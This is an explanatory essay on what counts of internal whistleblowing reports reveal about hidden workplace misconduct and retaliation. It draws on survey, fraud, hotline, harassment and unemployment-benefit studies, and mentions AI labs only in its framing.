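# What internal whistleblowing and retaliation reveal about hidden misconduct, from corporate hotlines to AI labs

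## What a count of internal reports can and cannot show

Internal whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone inside the organisation where it happens, or to someone acting for that organisation. Large employers commonly have formal channels for this and count the reports they receive each year. Boards and regulators are often tempted to judge conduct by that count. Whether the count is a good guide to conduct now matters at companies that build advanced AI systems too, where only staff can see many things that outsiders would like to know about.

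A low tally looks like good news. It may be, but staff who have learned to keep quiet produce the same low number.

### Channels, external reports and retaliation

An internal reporting channel is any way an organisation gives its people to report wrongdoing or danger to someone inside it or acting for it. The simplest is a conversation with one's manager. Other channels lead to the personnel department, the legal department or a board committee, usually the audit committee. Some organisations also have a neutral ombuds office that hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do, generally without opening a formal investigation. A hotline takes reports by telephone or web form, and is often run by an outside firm and open to anonymous reports.

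Company hotlines now often take reports by web form and email as well as by telephone. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 46% of the tips made through formal mechanisms used a web form, 34% used email and 23% used a telephone line. Many whistleblowers went to a person instead, and 32% of those went first to their direct supervisor. A company that counts only hotline reports will therefore miss many concerns that staff have already raised in person.

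An external report goes to a regulator, a court, a legislator, the press or the public.

Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported. Open forms, such as dismissal, demotion and loss of pay, leave a written record. Subtle forms mostly don't. Colleagues stop talking to the reporter, meeting invitations stop coming, and the next performance review is worse. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), an article on an older US survey, lists treatment ranging from snubs by fellow employees and harassment to pay cuts. Subtle retaliation is hard to prove, and the reporter may not be certain it is happening.

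### Three terms behind one number

Any count of internal reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = incidents × share witnessed × reporting rate

Incidents are all cases of misconduct. The share witnessed is the fraction of incidents that a colleague saw or learned of. The reporting rate is the fraction of witnessed incidents that somebody reports. If each incident counts once, however many people report it, the equation holds by definition for any organisation and any kind of misconduct.

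A company can receive fewer internal reports than another of the same size and still have more witnessed misconduct. Suppose witnesses at Company A see 100 incidents in a year and report 60% of them, while witnesses at Company B see 200 and report 20%. A receives 60 reports and B receives 40, a third fewer. Yet B has twice as many witnessed incidents and four times as many unreported ones, 160 compared with 40.

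The hidden part is larger still, because some incidents have no witness. If colleagues see half of all incidents at both companies, A has 200 incidents and 140 of them never become reports, while B has 400 and 360 never do. (Audits and accidents will bring some of these to light anyway.)

An outsider who knows only the number of reports has one equation with three unknowns, and the same problem affects trends. If reports fall by 20% from one year to the next, misconduct may have fallen by 20%, or it may have risen by 25% while the reporting rate fell from 50% to 32%, since 1.25 × 0.32 ÷ 0.50 is also 0.8. To tell these apart, an observer needs an independent estimate of at least one of the unknowns. For example, dividing 60 reports by a trustworthy reporting rate of 0.6 gives A's 100 witnessed incidents.

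Retaliation lowers the reporting rate. When a company dismisses someone for reporting misconduct, others who hear about it become less likely to report, while the misconduct continues. Misconduct may even increase, because people who don't expect to be reported have less to fear. A low count can therefore mean either that staff are behaving well or that they are afraid to report. *Whistleblower erwarten einen Dialog* (2026), from the hotline software vendor SpeakUp, shows almost four times as many reports per employee at small organisations as at very large ones, but warns against concluding that small organisations have more misconduct.

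The reversal in the example has also occurred in real hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied eight nursing units in two hospitals where a larger medical team was already counting drug errors. Over six months, that team's investigators read patients' charts and asked nurses and pharmacists to report mistakes. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff on how well their unit worked together and how well its nurse manager led it. She expected the better-led units to have fewer recorded errors, but they had more.

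She proposed that staff on the well-led units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, so more of their mistakes were recorded. To check, she sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error figures nor the questionnaire results. He observed the units, interviewed their staff and ranked the units by openness, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. The study covered only eight units and had no true error count to compare with the recorded one, so it cannot rule out that the well-led units really did make more mistakes. It was still an early sign that a count of recorded errors can reflect openness as much as the number of mistakes made. Researchers with access to some two million hotline reports have since tested the idea on companies, using later lawsuits.

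### What surveys put into the equation

Company records cannot supply the second and third terms, because silent witnesses leave no record. Surveys can try, by asking employees directly.

The largest effort of this kind is *The Global Business Ethics Survey* from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US membership body for people who run corporate ethics programmes. The polling company Ipsos questioned 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. Respondents came from an online panel, worked at least 20 hours a week for a single employer, and saw a list of 26 kinds of misconduct. In the median country, 65% had observed at least one in the past 12 months. Of those, 72% had reported what they saw, and 46% of the reporters said they had suffered retaliation after some or all of their reports.

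ECI (2025) announced the newest US edition in January 2025. It covers more than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies and uses data from 2023. Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct, 64% of the observers had reported it, and 49% of those who reported it perceived retaliation.

The two sets of percentages are easier to compare when converted to people per 100 employees. The figures in the first column are approximate because multiplying medians across countries does not give an exact result.

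| Per 100 employees | ECI, 42 countries | ECI, US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 65 | 46 |
| Saw it and reported | 47 | 29 |
| Saw it and said nothing | 18 | 17 |
| Reported and perceived retaliation | 22 | 14 |

The international sample has about 60% more reporters than the American one but almost the same number of silent witnesses. The second row alone does not show this.

A count of internal reports can fall because there is less misconduct or because a smaller share of the people who see it report it. In the US, observed misconduct and the share of observers who reported it both fell between 2020 and 2023. That share went from 71% to 64%, and it had been 75% in 2017. At a company where misconduct had not changed since 2017, a drop from 75% to 64% would by itself have cut the number of reports by about 15%, and a compliance officer might well have presented that to the board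 as progress.

However, these percentages don't fit directly into the equation, because ECI counts people and the equation counts incidents. If three colleagues see the same theft and each has a 40% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Incidents that many people see should then be reported much more often than the survey percentages suggest. But colleagues' decisions may not be independent. Three who work for the same frightening manager are likely to stay quiet together, and in that case the rate for incidents is close to the rate for people.

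The levels also depend heavily on who asks and how. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute, in which 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity at work in the past year. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a poll of more than 1,000 Americans, 22% had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct. The employment law firm that commissioned the poll represents whistleblowers and has an interest in the subject. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* uses Gallup's data to put the reporting rate at 40%, far below ECI's 64% or 72%. A list of 26 prompts probably helps people remember more incidents, including minor ones that a single question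 about "unethical" conduct would miss. If a company estimates witnessed incidents by dividing its count of reports by a survey's reporting rate, the estimate will be nearly twice as high with a rate of 40% as with 72%.

### Why self-reported retaliation is a weak measure

The retaliation figures deserve more caution than the others because respondents have to infer someone else's motive. A poor review after a report may be revenge, or it may be a fair judgment of the person's work. ECI uses the term "perceived retaliation" in its US edition. The timing lends these perceptions some weight. According to ECI, in earlier rounds the first acts of retaliation came within three weeks of the report, and further acts usually continued for a year or longer.

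Surveys can also understate retaliation. ECI surveys people who currently have a job, so it misses reporters who were fired and have not found new work. More important, only people who reported can describe retaliation for reporting, and the witnesses who expected the worst treatment are the most likely to have kept silent. If fear silenced every witness at a company, there would be no retaliation to measure. ECI has also noted that retaliation has historically risen when reporting has risen. This could be because the additional reporters had previously, and correctly, judged reporting too dangerous, or because managers retaliate more when they receive more reports.

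Comparisons over time are also shaky. The US survey that IR Impact covered put retaliation at 22% of reporters, up from 15% two years before. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put it at 44%, up from 22% in 2013, but retaliation is unlikely to have doubled in so few years. ECI has since changed its questions on reporting and retaliation, and its global median now covers 42 countries instead of 10. Past figures also differ between releases. The 2018 release gave the reporting rate as 69%, while the 2025 release gives 75% for 2017, perhaps because the later series includes only for-profit employers. The figures roughly support the claim that a large minority of people who report misconduct believe they suffered retaliation, but they can't support a ranking of companies or much of a trend.

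Changes in law that made losing a job less costly are a better test of how fear affects reporting, because the affected workers did not choose those changes.

### Frauds that came to light

ACFE instead starts with frauds that have already been discovered and asks how they were detected. Between July and September 2025, it invited its certified members to describe online the largest case of insider fraud each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who did it. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these came from 143 countries and territories.

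Tips brought 43% of these frauds to light, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their reports exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers and suppliers. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

In ACFE's survey, victim organisations with hotlines typically had smaller and shorter frauds, but how much of the difference the hotlines caused is unknown. The median fraud cost $100,000 and lasted 12 months where the organisation had a hotline, against $150,000 and 17 months where it had none. All 18 anti-fraud controls on ACFE's list went with lower losses, and a written code of conduct went with a bigger reduction (50%) than a hotline did (33%). A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. More probably, organisations that adopt one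 control adopt most of them, and are better run in ways the survey does not capture. Size also complicates the comparison, since 85% of victims with 100 or more employees had a hotline, against 24% of smaller ones, and the smallest organisations had the highest median losses.

A count can easily mislead without a base rate, as another of ACFE's claims shows. Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% worked where staff received fraud training and 29% did not, from which ACFE concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67% of all the victim organisations trained their employees, so about 67% of the tipsters would have had training even if it made no difference. The evidence for an effect is the small gap between 67% and 71%.

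By design, the sample includes only detected frauds with an identified culprit, and it is tilted towards large ones. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, but we cannot infer from that figure what share of all frauds is detected.

### Frauds that did not

The best-known estimate of that share comes from *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), which uses the aftermath of Enron's collapse. In late 2001 the energy company failed in an accounting scandal and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which then audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. All of Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to check the books closely, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were looking for similar frauds.

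The reasoning assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies before the collapse, and that the scrutiny afterward exposed all the fraud those clients had already begun. Then the rate of fraud found among Andersen's former clients is the true rate, and the rate found at other companies is the rate detected under normal vigilance. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of frauds normally detected. If, say, 6 in 100 former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, against 2 in 100 other companies, one fraud in three would normally be detected.

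Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and looked at misconduct that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The ratio, which estimates the share of fraud that comes to light, was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting restatements that went beyond clerical error, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Their best estimate pools the first two measures, where a new auditor's scrutiny should have the most effect. It is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which suggests that about two frauds in three stay hidden.

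They then used the same kind of calculation that gives Company A's incidents from its reports. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10% of companies committing such fraud in any year, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

This estimate depends mostly on the first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, which looks odd given Andersen's reputation. Dyck and colleagues tested it on eight measures of actual or likely accounting fraud for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference. The second assumption, that the scrutiny exposed every fraud, is surely false in the strict sense,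 but that error makes the estimate of hidden fraud too low. On the other hand, nervous new auditors may have demanded restatements that settled ones would reasonably have let pass, which would make the hidden share look too big, at least on the restatement measure. Some of the samples are also small, with only 21 frauds in the auditor-exposed category. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one fraud in four came to light and one company in seven was engaged in fraud, so the figures have changed with the data and the method.

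"Fraud" here includes alleged fraud, since the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent. "Detected" means that the public found out, which is a different test from the one in the reporting equation. In some of the cases that investors never heard about, an accountant may have told her manager or a director may have read a memo, but the study still counts those frauds as hidden. The one-third is therefore not a reporting rate, and it describes only accounting at big American companies two decades ago. Researchers don't seem to have had an equivalent of Andersen's collapse for studying safety shortcuts or harassment.

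## Two million hotline reports and the lawsuits that followed

Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed only accounting fraud, whereas company hotlines take reports about nearly every kind of workplace misconduct. Companies seldom let outsiders study the records of these reports, so two accounting professors obtained them from NAVEX Global, the world's largest provider of hotline systems. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies.

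The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed US companies to provide a channel for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Before this study, there was little academic research on whether employees used these channels. Some companies did not even have one. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that have told the Securities and Exchange Commission since 2008 that a missing or inadequate hotline or whistleblower policy was a serious weakness in their controls.

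### What the records held

NAVEX did not give Stubben and Welch the text of the reports or anything that identified the reporter or the accused. They could see each report's category, whether the reporter stayed anonymous, how the reporter had learned of the problem, whether managers allegedly knew of it, and how long it had been going on. They could also see how long the company's review took and how it ended. Two harassment reports, one about a crude joke and one about an assault, could still look the same in the data.

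They built three measures from these records to show how actively a company used its system: the number of reports, the amount of information in them, and how often managers opened them. Staff largely determine the first two, while managers decide how often to open reports.

| Subject of the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Personnel matters, such as discrimination, harassment and breaches of personnel policy | 54.9% |
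| Business integrity, such as bribery, conflicts of interest and false records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| No category from NAVEX | 8.7% |

Congress required these channels with accounting in mind, but only 0.7% of the two million reports, or about 14,000, concerned accounting. Across 1,000 companies from 2004 to 2017, that is at most about one accounting report per company per year. Personnel complaints outnumber accounting reports by almost 80 to 1, so the total number of reports provides little direct evidence about accounting fraud.

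The mix of reports also changed with events outside the companies. The share of accounting reports fell after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered money to people who reported to regulators. The share of personnel reports peaked in 2017, around the time of #MeToo. Harassment was not new in 2017, so the peak more likely came from people being more willing to report it.

### More trouble or earlier repair

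A rise in hotline reports may mean that more is going wrong, in which case lawsuits should follow, or that managers are hearing about problems early enough to fix them, in which case lawsuits should become rarer. Stubben and Welch also list reasons why a busy hotline might do harm. For example, poor performers who expect to lose their jobs may file weak complaints to gain legal protection, and the reports leave a paper trail that a court can order the company to hand over.

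Companies A and B from the earlier example show how both readings can make sense. Witnesses at A report 60 of the 100 incidents they see, and witnesses at B report 40 of 200. Suppose an incident has a 1% chance of ending in a lawsuit if somebody reports it, because managers can usually put it right, and a 5% chance if nobody does. A can then expect 2.6 lawsuits and B can expect 8.4, so the company with more reports has fewer lawsuits. At a third company, C, witnesses see 200 incidents, as at B, but report 60% of them, as at A. C receives 120 reports and can expect 5.2 lawsuits, more of both than A. Across a thousand real companies, whether more reports go with more or fewer lawsuits depends on whether the companies differ mainly in how much goes wrong or in how much of it staff report.

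A regression estimates that direction. In simplified form it looks like this:

lawsuits in later years = a + b × hotline use now + c × other company characteristics + error

The number b is positive if companies differ mostly as A and C do, and negative if they differ mostly as A and B do. The equation has to include the other characteristics because, for instance, a company with more employees will tend to have more reports and more lawsuits.

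Stubben and Welch found that b was negative. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, their post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. The effects in the post are for an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use. If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average would use its hotline more than about 84% of companies do. A material lawsuit is one large enough to matter to investors.

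| One standard deviation more use | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

The one-year figures appear to have changed slightly between drafts, since Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives 3.8% and 9.1%. The published article links the result specifically to report volume and adds that companies with more reports received fewer and smaller government fines.

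### What else could produce these numbers

Good management could cause both heavy hotline use and fewer lawsuits, and the 2018 summary gives this some support. Companies that used their hotlines actively were older and more profitable than others. Among large listed companies, those with weak governance, meaning rules that protect managers from shareholders, used their hotlines less. So did companies with more discretionary accruals, which are accounting entries that depend on managers' estimates and that researchers treat as a sign of manipulated earnings. The accruals pattern is worrying because it suggests that hotlines were used least at some of the companies whose accounts most needed checking.

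Stubben and Welch adjusted for characteristics they could measure, but a regression cannot adjust for a chief executive's honesty if no dataset records it. The fact that the lawsuits came after the reports doesn't solve this problem, because a well-run company usually stays well run for years. They fairly describe their results as consistent with early repair, but later in the same summary they write that more reporting "indicates an effort by management to get ahead of problems", which a correlation can't establish.

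Whether hotline reports prevent lawsuits matters more to a manager deciding whether to promote the hotline than to an outsider trying to judge conduct. If trustworthy companies receive more reports and also have less trouble, a high count is a good sign even if the reports prevent nothing. But the relationship between reports and lawsuits is weak. On the three-year estimate, a company that would otherwise have 10 material lawsuits pending would have 9.3 if its hotline use were one standard deviation higher. Differences between industries, or a single bad year, could easily hide a difference that small.

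Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because harm that stays hidden doesn't lead to them. Staff who are too frightened to use a hotline may also be too frightened to sue, which would make companies with few reports look better than they are. The estimates would then understate the link between reporting and good conduct. They could also overstate it, because a company that hears of a problem early may settle it privately, so the same misconduct occurs without a lawsuit.

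Some of the drop could come from legal protection. *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020) describes two 1998 Supreme Court rulings that let US companies defend themselves against certain harassment suits by pointing to their training and complaint procedures. *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes's study of hotlines, quotes a lawyer who believes that many employers set them up for legal cover and never follow up on the complaints. All the companies in the NAVEX data had a hotline, so having one can't explain the differences between them. But a record of many completed reviews might still help a company in court, and could lower settlements without any change in how people behave.

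A large share of reports are personnel complaints, so it matters which reports carry useful information. *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* (Welch, 2020) compares first-hand reports with second-hand ones, which come from people who heard about a problem without experiencing it. Managers who reviewed the reports were 47.7% more likely to find second-hand ones true. Companies with more second-hand reports from employees had fewer lawsuits and lower settlements in the following year, but first-hand reports showed no such link. Welch suggests that first-hand reports include more personal grievances, and that many valid ones are never made because the people affected fear retaliation. If the difference is real, a board would learn more by counting second-hand reports separately than by watching the total.

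Welch wrote that article for a trade magazine, and some of its details don't match the academic versions. It gives the sample as roughly 5,000 public companies, about five times the number in the journal. It also says that active users had fewer complaints to the federal workplace safety agency, but the 2018 summary found no association with reports to regulators. Its claim of 46% fewer negative news stories should therefore be treated with some caution.

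NAVEX benefits from a finding that busy hotlines are healthy, and it published a popular version of the research on its own website. The study was peer-reviewed, but its sample contains only NAVEX clients, and other researchers can't repeat the work unless the company gives them access to the data. One observation in the popular version, *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, doesn't depend on the regression. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams had a goal of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

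Thinner evidence from outside NAVEX supports the same conclusion. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), found that report volume varied widely between companies and was generally higher at those with more mature whistleblowing practices. It also found that 58% of companies had not asked staff in the past year for their views on the whistleblower programme or the climate for speaking up. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used US government records of whistleblower cases and found that companies misreported their finances less than a control group for at least two years after employees made allegations. This is better evidence that reports can change conduct, but these cases had reached the government, and complaints that stay inside a company may have less effect.

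### Complaint procedures that drive people out

If hotlines help companies by letting them fix problems early, a new complaint procedure should make a workplace better for the people it is meant to protect. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) tested this for formal grievance procedures, which let victims of harassment file a complaint within the company and ask for a hearing. They counted women in management rather than complaints, because a new procedure can raise the number of complaints even if harassment stays the same. Harassment often makes women quit, so the number of women in managerial jobs should be higher some years later if a procedure reduces harassment and lower if it makes matters worse.

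They surveyed 805 private US employers in 2002 about when each had introduced its policies. They matched the answers to the annual workforce counts that larger employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The data cover 1971 to 2002. By 2002, 98% of the employers had a grievance procedure. The model compares each workplace before and after it adopted a grievance procedure, which controls for lasting differences between workplaces, such as industry. It also adjusts for other personnel policies, the make-up of the workforce, and trends in each state and industry.

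On average across all the employers, the share of managers who were Asian American women fell after employers adopted a grievance procedure. The changes for white, black and Hispanic women were too small to distinguish from zero. The declines were much clearer in the workplaces with the fewest women managers, where women held less than 6.7% of managerial jobs. Dobbin and Kalev estimate that in these workplaces the share of managers fell over several years by 14% for African American women, 10% for Latinas and 10% for Asian American women. Where women held more than 37.5% of managerial jobs, the declines for black and Asian American women disappeared and the share of Hispanic women rose, while the share of white women may have fallen.

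The 2020 article, written for managers, says more broadly that the total number of women in management declined, but the average results from 2019 don't support that for every group. The underlying numbers are also small. In 2002, black women held 1.8% of managerial jobs in the average workplace, so a 14% fall from that level would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

Employers chose when to introduce these procedures, and some may have done so after a scandal that was already driving women away. A scandal might equally have prompted employers to introduce harassment training for managers, but in the same data, the share of women in management rose where they did so. The rise was about 16% for white women in the workplaces with the fewest women managers. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the timing of scandals explains the losses. Manager training did not improve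 the results of a grievance procedure when an employer had both.

Dobbin and Kalev blame retaliation. They cite a survey of federal workers in which 66% of the women who had complained of harassment faced retaliation. They also describe procedures that protect the accused better than the complainant. Word of a confidential complaint gets out, employers seldom move or dismiss the harasser, and some keep the verdict secret even from the woman who won. By their account, only about one victim in ten files a formal complaint. If those who complain leave, the company loses the people who were willing to report.

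A more recent change at the US Postal Service gives a cleaner test of what extra complaints do. Narayan (2024), in *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, studied its move in November 2018 from telephone and postal complaints to a mainly online system. Workers did not choose the change, so it is a natural experiment. Complaints with at least one sex-based allegation rose by about 40%, mostly in counties with better broadband access. An online form is very unlikely to have caused that much more discrimination, especially mainly where internet access was better, so the rise must have come almost entirely from a higher reporting rate.

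Narayan then compared counties with good and poor broadband, before and after the switch. The gaps between men and women in turnover, hiring and promotion did not change. Her estimates suggest that a 10% rise in sex-based complaints alters women's share of departures or recent hires by less than about 1%. The extra complaints seem to have caused neither the backlash that Dobbin and Kalev found nor the improvement expected if complaints led to early repair. The Postal Service is a heavily unionised public employer, where people who complain may have more protection than staff at a private company. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that more reports will improve conduct by themselves.

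### The newest figures from the vendor

Many companies use NAVEX's annual benchmark to judge whether their hotline count is normal. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 2025, made to 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest so far, up from 1.57 the year before and 1.26 in 2021. NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, treats the rise as good news.

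Reporting rates vary widely around the median. A tenth of the organisations received 0.3 reports per 100 employees or fewer, and another tenth received 13.6 or more. Misconduct per employee is unlikely to vary 45-fold, even across industries. Some of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. Those that also log conversations with managers, emails and letters had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, against 1.06 for those that track only the telephone line and the web form. A company can double its count by starting to record in-person reports, with no change in conduct or trust.

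NAVEX also leaves out every organisation that received fewer than 10 reports in the year, which removes many of the quietest companies. The rule especially distorts the figures for small organisations, since a company with 200 employees is included only if it has at least 5 reports per 100 employees. The median was 3.27 for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees and around 1 for larger ones, and some of that difference must come from the rule.

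In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, down from 65% in 2009. The median substantiation rate was 44%, excluding reports with too little information for the company to reach a conclusion. Investigators confirmed about half of the named reports and a third of the anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters can be harder to question, so the lower rate doesn't show that they are less truthful. Only 31% of them returned to the system after reporting, though this was the highest share in five years.

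Complaints of retaliation made up 1.20% of all reports in 2025, up from 0.96% in 2022. The 2025 share is about 28,000 reports, or one for every 2,700 employees. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's US survey, roughly one employee in seven had reported misconduct and believed they had suffered retaliation for it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The survey covers reports made to anyone, including a supervisor, while the benchmark counts each report only under its main issue and may miss a retaliation claim inside a harassment complaint. But these differences don't easily explain a gap of several hundred times. Most people who believe they suffered retaliation for a report evidently don't file another through the company's system. Investigators upheld 16% of the retaliation complaints on which they reached a conclusion.

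## What happened to complaints when losing a job became less costly

Surveys don't reliably show how much fear keeps people quiet, so economists have studied what workers do when losing a job becomes more or less costly. Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance and sometimes raises or cuts benefits sharply, often for reasons unrelated to how employers treat their staff.

### How a change in benefits can reveal silence

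Suppose workers keep quiet about hazards mainly because they fear losing their jobs. Unemployment benefits replace part of a dismissed worker's wages for a limited time, so if a state raises its benefits, dismissal costs workers less and some who had kept quiet should complain. If workplaces are no more dangerous than before, the extra complaints must be about the kind of hazard that workers used to see and not report.

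In the reporting equation, this means that benefits change the reporting rate but not the number of incidents. A 10% rise in complaints then means a 10% rise in the reporting rate. We still don't know the rate itself, which could have gone from 5% to 5.5% or from 50% to 55%.

The reasoning fails if benefits also change conduct. For example, workers with a better safety net might take less care. Dahl and Knepper (2022) note in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* that other economists found supermarket cashiers became less productive after the government extended unemployment benefits during the recession that began in 2007. Less care would create more hazards, so the rise in complaints would overstate how many hazards had gone unreported before.

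But employers might take more care when workers are more willing to complain. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examines US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of these protections explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Fewer hazards would leave workers less to complain about, so the rise in complaints would understate how much they had held back before.

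### Safety complaints to the regulator

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used large increases in unemployment benefits to study how many workplace safety complaints employees at each facility filed with the regulator. When benefits went up, complaints, the violations that followed and the penalties also increased.

The rise in recorded violations suggests that workers with a better financial cushion weren't just filing more groundless complaints. But it doesn't prove that the extra complaints were as well founded as the earlier ones, because more inspections usually turn up more violations even if each inspection finds fewer.

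Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effects mainly at firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where they expected retaliation to be more likely. This fits the idea that fear had kept workers quiet, since workers who trust their employer have less reason to wait for better benefits before complaining. Badly run firms may also have had more violations to report, which would add to the effect there.

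An earlier draft with almost the same title, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely eliminated job losses for whistleblowers would raise complaints by 36.9%. By that estimate, for every 100 complaints workers filed, fear of losing their jobs kept them from filing about 37 more, or roughly one in four of the 137 they would otherwise have filed.

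The abstract of the published article does not repeat the 36.9% estimate. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because it describes a world in which whistleblowers never lose their jobs, while even generous benefits only reduce the cost of losing one. In the draft, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos say they ruled out that higher benefits drove the underlying misconduct. Without that check, the 27% could reflect new violations as well as existing ones that workers had previously not reported.

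US law already prohibited retaliation against these workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, explains in *Know your rights* that section 11(c) of its founding act protects anyone who files a complaint with it. Workers still responded to higher benefits, which suggests that many didn't trust the law to protect their jobs. Workers have only 30 days to report retaliation to OSHA. In an earlier version of their study, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that statutory protection improved safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties for retaliating.

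Even if complaints rose by 37%, most violations would still not be reported to the government. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards, such as unpaid overtime. Of those workers, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. If a 36.9% rise applied to them too, the share going to an agency would increase from 1.4% to 1.9%. The other 98% may fear kinds of retaliation that benefits don't compensate for, not know where to complain, or doubt that anyone will act.

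### Harassment charges after a benefit cut

Dahl and Knepper studied the opposite change, a cut in benefits, using every sexual harassment charge that workers filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2000 to 2016. In anonymous surveys, at least one US worker in 28 reports having been sexually harassed at work in the past year, but only one in 11,000 files a charge. By these figures, about one victim in 400 files.

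The number of charges fell by 37% between 2000 and 2015, while the share in which the worker also alleged retaliation rose from 52% to 72%.

To find out whether harassment had really fallen or more victims were keeping quiet, Dahl and Knepper looked at the share of charges that had merit. The EEOC counts a charge as having merit if the company settles, if the worker withdraws the charge after receiving some benefit, or if investigators find reasonable cause to believe it. The link between this share and silence comes from a simple model of the victim's decision. Leaving out some terms, a victim files a charge if:

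expected gain from filing ≥ chance of losing the job × (current pay − expected income after losing it)

Expected income after losing a job depends on the chance of finding another one, the pay in that job, and the unemployment benefit if the search fails. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week, and filing a complaint carries a 40% chance of losing her job. If she loses it, she has a 50% chance of finding another at the same pay. With a benefit of $535 a week, her expected income after dismissal is $767.50, or $232.50 less than she earns now. The expected cost of filing is 40% of that loss, or $93 a week. If the state cuts the benefit to $350, the expected cost rises to $130.

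She will now file only if she expects to gain more than $130. Victims of severe harassment have more to gain on average, because their charges are more likely to succeed and the compensation is higher. Victims of milder or less clear-cut harassment are therefore the first to stop filing. Suppose that 21 of 100 charges have merit, and that after a benefit cut 25 victims with weaker cases stay silent. The EEOC then receives 75 charges, and the share with merit rises from 21% to 28% because fewer victims come forward.

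In July 2013, with its unemployment fund close to insolvency, North Carolina cut its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. This halved the most a worker could receive, to about $7,000. The state also tightened eligibility, and its workers lost access to as many as 47 more weeks of federal benefits. Within about two years, the share of short-term unemployed people who received benefits fell from 33% to 10%.

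Dahl and Knepper compared North Carolina with nearby Southern states that had not changed their unemployment benefits. Before the cut, the share of charges with merit moved in parallel in both groups. Afterwards it rose in North Carolina by 7 percentage points relative to the others, from a base of 21%, and it stayed higher for the three years they tracked. When they instead compared North Carolina with a weighted mix of states with similar labour markets, the rise was more than 8 points. Six other states also cut the maximum duration by six weeks but left weekly benefits unchanged, so the most a worker could draw fell by about $2,000 on average, compared with nearly $7,000 in North Carolina. Georgia showed a similar rise, but results in the other five were inconsistent.

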